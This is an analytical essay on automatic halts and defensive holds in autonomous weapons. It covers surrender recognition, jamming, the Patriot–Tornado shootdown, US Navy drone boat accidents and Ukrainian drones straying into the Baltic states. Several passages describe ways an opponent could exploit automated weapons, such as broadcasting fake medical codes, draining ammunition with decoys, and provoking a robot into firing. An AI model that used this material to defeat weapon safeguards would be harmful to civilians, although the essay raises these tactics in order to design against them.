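Different software alone does not keep detectors from failing together. The three detectors in *AegisBench* have very different designs, but all three failed in the same low light. Pairing an ordinary camera with a thermal one would work better, because a thermal camera doesn't need daylight. Some weapons already combine different types of sensor. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery munition that searches for vehicles with infrared sensors, millimetre-wave radar and a radiometer, which measures natural microwave emissions. It attacks only if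 an object meets at least two of three criteria, which cover shape, material and temperature.

Even these sensors can all miss the same difference. Hinck and colleagues also show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics. Small emblems are almost the only visible difference. They have the same shape, are made of the same metal, and have engines that run equally hot, so the medics' vehicle would meet all three criteria for a target.

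A manufacturer who tests the targeting software and the monitor separately, then multiplies the two error rates, assumes that *s* is zero. To estimate *s*, testers have to run both on the same scenes, including dark, smoky and dusty ones, and count how often both are wrong.

### What on-board sensors cannot find out

Better sensors would reduce many of these errors, but some reasons to stop leave nothing at the target for a sensor to detect.

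| Reason to stop | What the weapon might detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bus pulls up | A large new object beside the lorry | Who is on board |
| The target is an ambulance | A painted emblem or a radio signal | An emblem hidden by mud or darkness |
| A ceasefire begins | A start time loaded before launch | A ceasefire agreed after launch |
| The commander changes the order | Nothing | The new order |
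| Destroying the lorry no longer brings a military advantage | Perhaps that the lorry has already burned out | That the battle has moved elsewhere |
| Soldiers surrender | Raised hands or a flag, in good conditions | Unfamiliar signals and people out of view |

The people who need protection could supply some of the missing information. Hinck and colleagues propose a protective emblem that machines can read. A hospital would broadcast a radar signal carrying its position and a secret code. An approaching weapon would check both against a database, exchange a second radio signal with the hospital, and then break off the attack. The hospital might get up to 30 seconds' warning.

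A weapon that has lost its link can't check the database. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could step in when the check fails, but that also requires a link. The weapon could carry a copy of the database, which would go out of date. It could also abort on the radar signal alone, but then an army could protect its tanks by copying the signal. The proposal is more promising for fixed hospitals than for medics on foot, who can't carry a radar transmitter.

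Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, made an early attempt to write down a full set of stopping conditions in *Humanitarian Algorithms*. Each time the weapon senses a target, it creates a "codified key", a time-stamped record of what the target appears to be, whether it is hostile, what else is nearby and how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left. The key then triggers one of 14 switching rules.

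Several of these rules are automatic halts. Rule 8 has the weapon track a target that has surrendered without attacking it. Under Rule 10, a missile aborts if it detects that the "man planting a road-side bomb" is really a toddler playing marbles. Rule 11 stops attacks when a ceasefire timetable takes effect, and Rule 12 prevents an attack from starting after a fault in the sensors, hardware or software. Other rules disarm or destroy a weapon that can't move or has been captured. If one key triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for another key and cancels any action it hasn't carried out. This default is sensible for a weapon that is still searching, but may be too slow for a missile two seconds from impact.

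Musandu's rules identify the right events more often than they explain how to detect them. Musandu deliberately left out computer code and specific learning methods, so there is nothing to test. The ceasefire rule is the easiest to build because a clock can enforce a stored timetable. But Musandu has the weapon apply the rule together with a command centre, which it can't reach without communications. Rule 12 covers only attacks that haven't begun, so a camera failure during the final dive would need a separate rule.

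Musandu also argues that a weapon may use what it learns unsupervised to restrain an attack but never to start one. This is a good principle for abort conditions, because if the weapon learns something wrong, the result is a false halt instead of a wrong attack. Rule 9 lets a weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile, which is hard to reconcile with this principle.

### Whether machines can recognise surrender

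Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The protection covers anyone an attacker should recognise as having surrendered, even if the attacker fails to look.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, gives two reasons why recognising surrender will be difficult for machines. First, it is harder to see that a soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands than to identify a soldier. Second, the signals differ between countries and between kinds of unit, so Sparrow thinks recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. The attacker also has to judge whether the intention is real, because soldiers sometimes fake surrender to gain an advantage, which the law of war prohibits as perfidy.

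*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law doesn't require attackers to guess whether a soldier intends to surrender. The soldier has to make that intention clear, usually by laying down arms and raising hands. The article says that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some existing weapons already do. It adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot doesn't have to notice everything that an infantryman in the trench would.

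The reply is right about mind-reading, but surrender is less standardised than it implies. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, note that a white flag traditionally means a wish to negotiate, and that some states reject it as a sign of surrender. At Goose Green in the Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers were shot dead when they went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. One group of Argentines was apparently surrendering, but another was not. Since people on the spot can misread a flag, a classifier that labels it "surrender" doesn't establish that everyone nearby is surrendering.

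Soldiers have surrendered to machines. Jasutis and colleagues describe a Ukrainian scheme in which a Russian soldier calls a hotline, then waits at an agreed place and raises his hands when a drone arrives. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and it leads him to Ukrainian troops. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) reports President Zelensky's account of Russian troops surrendering to Ukrainian robots in July 2025. The drones in the hotline scheme had human operators, so those surrenders show that a person can accept a surrender over a video link, but they are little evidence of what software would do without that link.

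Reliable recognition can also be exploited. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy that broadcasts medical codes until the enemy's software holds fire, and then releases attack drones. The article calls this a compliance paradox, because the more faithfully a system respects protected signs, the easier it is to exploit. It argues that the existing ban on perfidy covers such tricks, because otherwise armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the signs.

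Enforcing a ban requires evidence, and a weapon without a communications link may leave none. Sparrow observes that a fake surrender might go unpunished if the weapon couldn't transmit what it saw before it was destroyed. There may also be no operator logs or video to show whether the attack itself was lawful (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An on-board recorder would help only if somebody recovered it.

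Scholars also disagree about how good the machine has to be. Sparrow distinguishes three standards: how soldiers actually perform, how they would perform if they took every reasonable care, and near perfection. The first standard can be low. Jasutis and colleagues recount how an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender, were told by a military lawyer that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and killed them both. Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller argue in *Beyond the Ban* that machines may eventually comply with the law better than soldiers in some kinds of combat. That would meet the first standard, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a surrendered soldier has a right to the care a conscientious person would take.

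As with other reasons to stop, the time between release and impact matters a great deal. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo fired at a ship in plain view. If the ship surrenders while the torpedo is running, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. The drone that has locked onto the lorry resembles that torpedo. A weapon on a "long leash" may search for hours, and nobody has checked whether the particular people it attacks have surrendered. Sparrow suggests that releasing it might even violate the ban on ordering that no one be left alive, though that depends on whether the ban requires armies to preserve the chance to surrender or only forbids them from deliberately denying it.

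Sparrow prefers to limit these weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to detect. A submarine normally surfaces to surrender, so a weapon like CAPTOR that attacks only submerged submarines is unlikely to hit one that has surrendered. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the gun to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing out, which a camera might detect in daylight. Infantry are the hardest case. If a searching weapon's sensors can't detect people at dusk, they can't detect raised hands then either, and on present evidence such a weapon shouldn't be used against infantry.

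## Holding position and firing only in defence

A weapon that a commander doesn't trust to search for targets alone may still be able to guard something in a defensive hold, firing only at what it classifies as an incoming threat. This suits a robot watching a road or a gun protecting a ship, because if jamming the link disarmed them, an enemy would jam it before every assault. A defensive hold is of little use for a drone that can't stay in the air for long.

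### How air-defence crews hold fire

Air-defence crews have worked under similar rules for decades. The United States and its NATO allies use three weapons control orders, which differ most in how they treat unidentified aircraft.

| Order | When the crew may fire | If an aircraft doesn't identify itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | At anything they haven't identified as friendly | They may fire |
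| Weapons tight | Only at what they have identified as hostile | They need other evidence that it is hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | They may fire only if it seems to be attacking, or on a direct order |

The strictest weapons control order allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A defensive hold allows only self-defence, because a direct order can't reach a weapon that is out of contact. The safety of either depends on how well the crew or the software recognises an attack.

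Some warships already automate the decision to fire in defence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, has an automatic mode in which it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without further commands. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses in 5 seconds. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, and the US policy exemption for local defence exists for the same reason.

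The Phalanx gun classifies an object as a threat mostly by whether it is moving fast and heading for the ship. Few harmless objects do both, but the test can still fail. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar, during an Iraqi missile attack. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, locked onto the chaff in an automatic mode and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

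### What to settle before contact is lost

The order "fire only in defence" leaves five things open, and a weapon out of contact can't ask about any of them.

| Setting | Loose rule | Tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threat | Anything that approaches | Something that has fired, or a missile on a collision course |
| What the weapon may defend | Itself and any friendly forces | One named ship, vehicle or position |
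| Zone | A circle around the weapon, wherever it goes | An area fixed on the map |
| Duration | Until the ammunition runs out | Until a set hour |
| How the hold ends | Any signal returns | An operator confirms the next state, or the weapon goes inert at the deadline |

The first two settings depend on each other. Soldiers may fire before the enemy does because waiting could get them killed. A robot alone at a crossroads has no crew to protect, so its owner can require it to wait until someone shoots at it. Waiting risks only the robot, which costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). That reasoning doesn't apply to a gun protecting a ship with 200 sailors, or to a robot with infantry sheltering behind it.

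A zone centred on the weapon moves with it. If a robot advances 200 metres every night, its "defensive" zone moves 1.4 kilometres in a week.

The time limit should also account for how the weapon recognises its own side. Armies change their encrypted identification codes regularly, often daily. A weapon that lost contact before the last change may get no valid reply from a friendly aircraft, and a rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility is then more dangerous.

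### Why a defensive hold isn't safe by default

Defensive fire counts as an attack under Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The duties to verify targets, take precautions and call off an attack therefore apply to a weapon that is holding position and firing only in defence. A manufacturer can't tell a legal reviewer that the weapon carries out no attacks in this state.

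Identification errors also matter more where attacks are rare. Suppose a robot guarding a track recognises 95 percent of attackers and mistakes 4 percent of everyone else for attackers. On a day when two attackers and 10 other people come by, about 17 percent of those it fires at will be the wrong people. With 50 other people the share is about half, and with 200 it is about 81 percent. The software is equally accurate in each case, so a test on a quiet range is a poor guide to how often the robot would fire at the wrong people beside a busy road.

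A person with a communications link can correct for this by finding out who is expected on the track, but an isolated unit often can't, even when people are present.

### The Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado strike aircraft and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and American witnesses.

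The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules.

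The board found eight contributory factors, one of which was how Patriot classified threats. Its computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

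The crew's isolation was another factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This link was degraded, and the crew had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The board considered that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

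The missing equipment may also have weakened a second check. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF mode and a simpler unencrypted one. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode, and the board believed that the poor connections might have contributed to this. If so, this was a common-cause failure, because the same shortage deprived the crew of both the air picture and the codes. The board concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more probable, although loading them might not have saved the Tornado. The board thought the aircraft most likely failed to reply because its IFF system had lost power, which could have prevented a reply in either mode.

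The airmen had no reason to suspect a fault, because ground crew had checked the encrypted IFF before engine start and certain power failures might not show in the cockpit. The airmen could use the procedure for returning with a broken IFF only if they knew it had failed. The published route home also did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

The most useful finding for a designer may be that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the Patriot crew had waited. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. A weapon in an automatic defensive hold could wait until the last moment when a shot would work, and fire only if the object still looked like a threat. The delay would be almost nothing against a missile 5 seconds away, but in this case it could have lasted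 much of the minute.

Harmless aircraft also vastly outnumbered missiles. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. If only one flight in a thousand had an unnoticed IFF fault, about 41 friendly flights would have given no IFF reply.

The board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary included research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the people who planned the use of airspace and those who operated in it. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. In May 2004 the ministry said that it was carrying out the recommendations. These changes mostly concerned British aircraft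 and airspace planning. The only published recommendation about Patriot itself was that British liaison officers follow up American action. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles also brought down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### Armed robots holding positions in Ukraine

A remote operator reportedly fired the gun in the best-known case of a robot holding a position on land in Ukraine, although reports from the war can give the impression that automatic defensive holds already work. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports that the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, spent 45 consecutive days on combat duty and stopped every Russian attempt to break through, with its operators in a shelter. According to Washington Technology, aerial drones watched the approaches,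 and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired after receiving confirmation of a threat.

A person therefore made the decision to fire, and had a much wider view than the robot's cameras could provide. The case is good evidence that a remotely controlled robot can hold a position, but almost no evidence of what software would do alone.

The accounts also differ on how continuously the robot held its position. The unit's commander told Business Insider, in *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, that it served at several positions and left every two days for about four hours of maintenance, later cut to two. With four-hour breaks, it would have been on duty about 92 percent of the time. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it withdrew to cover every evening, which would mean far less time on duty. In 24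 Канал's *Сам против российской пехоты* (2026), the manufacturer's chief executive also describes repeated trips back to reload, and appears to date the mission to summer 2024, while other versions put it in summer or December 2025. All these accounts come from the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer.

Remote control was still normal in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September, describes operators from the same unit firing a robot's machine gun at a line of trees while watching a video feed in a command centre. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, cites one manufacturer's estimate that at most 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

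When these robots lose contact, they rarely enter a planned defensive state. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that they either stop or become uncontrolled. Bidochko reports that when the video feed fails, a robot may get stuck in a shell hole or out in the open. Enemy jamming is one cause of lost contact, but the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Ukrainian forces also disrupt their own radio links.

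Some links fail far too often for a simple rule that puts a robot into a defensive hold whenever the link is lost. A Ukrainian company commander told CEPA, a Washington think tank, about an unarmed robot that carried a casualty 1.7 kilometres under a satellite connection that dropped every 5 metres. That is about 340 interruptions in two and a half hours, or one every 26 seconds. Under that rule, an armed robot would have transferred control of its gun from a person to software each time. A safer design would keep the gun locked during short interruptions and let the robot enter the hold only once it has stopped at a position that someone has already approved.

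Armies can also restore contact by moving the operator closer. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian robots rely on, blocked Russian military use in February 2026, as Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*. The next month, a Ukrainian commander said that soldiers were accompanying many Russian ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* attributes this to the soldiers having to steer the robots with handheld consoles. Staying close keeps the operator in control but exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to remove.

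A robot left to defend itself would also encounter people who aren't attacking. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely controlled ground robot near Lyman, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A robot programmed to treat anyone who approaches as a threat would have fired at them. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in areas where Ukrainian forces operate, and that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill.

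### Weapons that can only fire back

A more ambitious idea is to build a weapon that cannot attack first. The American engineer Eric Drexler called such defences active shields in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. Patell and Guest (2026) revive the idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that advanced AI will give it overwhelming military power. They define active shields as weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use.

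Some constraints are physical, such as bolting a gun to a harbour wall so that it can't threaten a city 100 kilometres away, whatever its software does. Others are logical, such as a lock that allows firing only when sensors indicate an attack. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons, though those locks restrain individuals and leave the military as a whole able to fire.

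A rival would need to be able to verify that the lock existed and that the owner couldn't remove it or secretly build weapons without one. Locked weapons would also have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest. Neither side should be able to fool the sensors. The owner might fake an attack to open the lock, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it closed.

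Guarding against one of these kinds of deception can leave the weapon more exposed to the other. Suppose a lock has two independent sensors, each of which detects 95 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of harmless situations. If both must detect an attack before the weapon can fire, false alarms fall to 0.04 percent, but the weapon misses nearly 10 percent of attacks. If either is enough, it misses only 0.25 percent, but false alarms rise to about 4 percent. An enemy would need to jam only one sensor to keep the weapon from firing under the first rule, or fool only one to make it fire under the second.

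Reassuring a rival government is also a different aim from protecting people near the weapon. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado fired under a self-defence rule and killed two allies. A lock that used the same broad criteria would have allowed the battery to fire.

Provocation is hard to prevent even with perfect sensors. An owner can send a robot to the edge of an enemy trench and wait for someone to shoot at it, which unlocks its weapon as designed. An enemy can fire from beside an occupied house to draw a response that kills the residents. If both sides have robots in defensive holds, one stray shot could start an exchange that nobody can stop. The rules therefore need to limit how a robot responds as well as when. For example, they could allow only a short burst at the source of the fire, and no fire towards buildings that the commander has marked as inhabited.

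An attacker can use decoys to drain the weapon's ammunition because it has to respond to them. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and can fire 75 a second, enough for roughly 20 seconds. If each target takes 2 seconds of fire, ten cheap drones could empty it before the real missile arrived. Raising the threshold for what counts as a threat would save ammunition but might let through a missile that looks like a decoy. A supervisor with a wider radar picture can sometimes tell the two apart, but an isolated gun may not have enough information to do so.

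A robot that fires only in defence can still take ground if it can move. If it advances, draws fire and shoots back, it is carrying out an assault, even if each shot is defensive. Ukraine already uses armed robots for attack as well as defence. Bidochko describes a machine-gun robot that an uncrewed boat landed on Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports a robot-only assault that Russian drones defeated that autumn. The same kind of vehicle can attack or defend, so a rival can't tell from its design which it is for.

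Tying the hold to a place would solve much of this last problem. Patell and Guest expect a geofence to be easier to agree on and harder to deceive than a ban on striking first, because the weapon only has to determine its location. A parked robot can use a simpler test that works even when satellite signals are jammed. It can be set to enter the hold only after it stops at an approved position, and to lock its gun if its wheels or tracks turn. The commander would still have to choose a position that harmless people are unlikely to approach.

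## How automatic halts fail under jamming

Jamming can make a weapon halt when nothing is wrong, or block the order or information that should have made it halt. Under spoofing, every onboard rule may work as designed but rely on a false location for the weapon. A measure that limits one of these failures can make another worse.

| Failure | How it shows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| False halt | Weapons idle or turn back, and nobody can find a reason afterwards | A reversible pause before any final step; a second sign of trouble besides silence |
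| Missed halt | Often only when somebody reports the damage | Permissions that lapse by themselves; too little fuel to reach a town |
| Halt in the wrong place | A live drone in a field, or a boat adrift in a shipping lane | Stopping places chosen before release; a different response near people |
| Confusion on a degraded link | Weapons in one group act on different orders | Numbered orders, and a fixed rule for conflicts |

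An army notices false halts because a drone that turns back is missing from the attack and its crew ask why. A missed halt happens while the weapon is out of contact, so people living near the impact may be the first to learn of it. An army that counts only the failures it sees will conclude that its halts are too sensitive and make them less sensitive, even if missed halts do more harm. A fair count requires examining strike sites and recovered weapons as well as mission logs.

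### Late orders, conflicting orders and divided groups

Suppose a commander orders a searching drone to stop, then learns that the reason was a mistake and orders it to resume. If a degraded link delivers the two orders in reverse, the drone stops unnecessarily. If the commander's latest order is to stop but an older order to resume arrives after it, the drone attacks against orders. Numbering the orders prevents both errors, because the drone can ignore any order with a lower number than one it has already received. Numbering doesn't help when the newest order never arrives, so permission to attack should expire, and a stop order should stand until a newer order replaces it.

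Orders can also conflict when more than one station can command a weapon. Jamming may leave a pilot and a headquarters each able to reach the drone but not each other, and the pilot may order it to continue while headquarters orders it to stop for a ceasefire. If each station numbers its own orders, the drone can't use the numbers to tell which order takes precedence. A sensible default is to apply the stricter order until someone with authority over both stations lifts it. An enemy who captures any one station can then stop the attack, but an army can probably accept that risk, since a station that can only stop weapons is much less dangerous in enemy hands than one that can start attacks.

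If an operator sends a stop order and gets no reply, either the order or the weapon's confirmation may have been lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two commanders whose messengers may never arrive can't both become certain that they have agreed on a plan, because each confirmation could also be lost and would itself have to be confirmed. Sending more messages makes agreement more likely but never certain. An operator who has had no reply shouldn't tell an ambulance crew that the road is safe until the weapon's own deadline has passed.

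Some weapons in a group may receive a stop order that others miss. If each of 20 drones has a 70 percent chance of receiving the order, on average 14 will stop and 6 will not. The chance that all 20 stop is less than one in a thousand. Sending the order five times raises that chance to about 95 percent if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but drones behind the same hill or near the same jammer will probably miss all five.

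A group of drones can be more dangerous when only some of them halt than when none do. If one drone checks the target area for civilians and others carry the explosives, the check may stop while the attack goes on. Making the whole group halt whenever any drone does would prevent this, but if each drone has a 2 percent chance of a false halt, a group of 20 has about a 33 percent chance. Linking only the drones that depend on each other makes more sense. A linked scout and striker would have about a 4 percent chance of a false halt.

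### Three accidents with US Navy drone boats

Three accidents with uncrewed US Navy boats in 2025 show several of these failures. No published account blames jamming, so they are evidence of how halts and safety locks behave, and only indirectly of what an enemy could do to them.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when some rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked overnight to tow them in, finishing at nine the next morning. Shelby Holliday and colleagues first reported the incident in The Wall Street Journal that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes their account. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same investigation, says more than a dozen boats idled.

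The boats ran Lattice, software made by the American defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software's configuration wasn't corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to the company, several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril also said the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests.

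Stopping is a reasonable response to commands that a boat can't accept, and nobody was hurt. But one fault stopped many boats at once and left them in the way. Idling is safe for a boat only if the water around it is clear or somebody can fetch it. The Navy had towboats and a whole night to use them, which it might not have off an enemy coast.

The second accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California, where a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea for a test. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported it. A Navy spokesperson said the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it.

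Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reprints a fuller account from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone boat was a GARC, a 16-foot craft from BlackSea Technologies, and it ran autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. A safety lock was supposed to keep that software off until the boat was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock sent a message that removed the lock by mistake.

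Once active, the software had to keep the drone boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to its towboat. The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. It then turned back towards the captain. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third towboat rescued the captain in the water. The episode lasted about three minutes.

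The rule makes sense in open water, but a boat under tow could not satisfy it. A single mistaken message removed the lock, and the towboat's captain could not restore it. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of platforms. The boats later got a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. For weapons too, a lock that someone must release by hand at the machine protects much better against a wrong message than one that any authorised message can open.

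The third accident came in July, again off California. Jeans reported for Reuters that August that one drone boat stalled during a test and, while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat from the footage as apparently a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as apparently a GARC, which seemed to continue on its course. Such a collision is one danger when only some machines in a group stop. The accounts don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it but failed to steer clear.

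A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failure and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The Pentagon didn't explain the pause, so the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Defense News (2026) reports that the Navy has since used GARCs in BALTOPS 2026, a large NATO exercise.

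### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

Electronic interference has had more serious results on NATO's border with Russia, where armed Ukrainian drones bound for Russian targets repeatedly strayed into neighbouring countries in 2026.

The Finnish cases are the best established. Four drones came down in Finland in March and April, and the police and Border Guard published their findings in September. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), they concluded that nobody had aimed the drones at Finland, and that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had affected their course. The weather factor was wind, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026). This explanation is plausible because a drone that can hold a heading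 but can't measure its position will drift 36 kilometres in an hour in a crosswind of 10 metres a second.

All four drones carried a few kilograms of explosive. One blew up when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the other three in controlled explosions. The German broadcaster DW reported at the time that the police had identified one as an AN196, but investigators later said that all four were a smaller type called Vendetta, about 2 metres across.

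Estonia has had many more incursions, but their causes are less certain. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) cites the defence minister, Martin Herem, who counted 39 drones on 12 days, six of which fell on Estonian territory. One hit a power station's chimney on 25 March. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, calls Russian electronic warfare the likely reason for that crash and for others in Latvia and Lithuania the same week. Herem was more cautious, and also listed route-programming mistakes and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes.

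Herem said that thousands of drones had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the period. If that means at least 2,000, no more than about 2 percent entered Estonian airspace. That rate is low for the army launching them, but the drones that strayed still set off air-raid alerts for people who were not at war. On 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night, and one warning covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Alerts were still sounding in Latvia and Estonia at the end of that month (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

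The most important case for autonomous targeting occurred in Latvia on 7 May, when three drones crossed from Russia and one exploded at an oil storage site 40 kilometres from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* considers two explanations. Ukraine's foreign minister said that investigations had proved Russia diverted the drones deliberately. The other explanation is that jamming may have left a drone to rely on its own recognition software, which mistook the Latvian depot for a similar-looking Russian one. This second explanation is conjecture, but if it is correct, the drone failed to halt when it was far outside its intended area and nobody could correct it, and it attacked because the tanks resembled its target.

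No government has published what these drones were set to do when they lost a signal. Some long-range drones follow a stored route without a link to an operator, so the rule that mattered may have been a geofence or a rule for losing the position fix. Whatever rules the four drones that entered Finland had, they didn't keep the drones out of the country or leave the explosives safe enough for the authorities to carry away. The three that failed to explode could have had fuzes that disarmed themselves or fuzes that were broken, so they aren't evidence of a successful halt.

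*Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that headed for the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September, then changed course and flew back towards Russia without crossing the border. A geofence could have caused the turn, but so could a recovered satellite signal or further interference. Estonia's air force commander reported only the turn, not its cause.

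When an automatic halt fails in this way, somebody else has to stop the drone. A Romanian military aircraft destroyed one over Estonia on 19 May, and NATO fighters shot down another over Latvia in June (Zavadska, 2026, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*). Herem said that keeping Estonia's own means of destroying drones ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people. Neighbouring countries pay for this air defence when a weapon's owner saves money by leaving out a halt.

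Just Security argues that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty whether or not it meant to send the drones there, because a violation doesn't require intent. It also argues that the March incursions should have alerted Russia's electronic warfare operators to the risk by May. The same reasoning applies to whoever programmes the drones.

### Why a halt may invite jamming

An enemy who knows that a weapon halts when it loses contact has a reason to jam it. Suppose an army releases 100 weapons, each able to make one strike, and the enemy jams 70 of them. If the jammed weapons halt, only 30 remain in action. If they continue unsupervised, all 100 remain in action, but at an unsupervised error rate of 5 percent, the 70 jammed weapons add an average of 3.5 wrongful strikes.

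The table also includes a compromise in which a jammed weapon may finish an attack a person has already approved but may not start a new one. It assumes that 40 of the 70 had an approved target before the jamming began, that 2 percent of those strikes go wrong, and that the error rate under supervision is 1 percent.

| What a jammed weapon does | Weapons in action | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
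| Halts | 30 | 0.3 |
| Finishes an approved attack, otherwise halts | 70 | 1.1 |
| Carries on, including searching for new targets | 100 | 3.8 |

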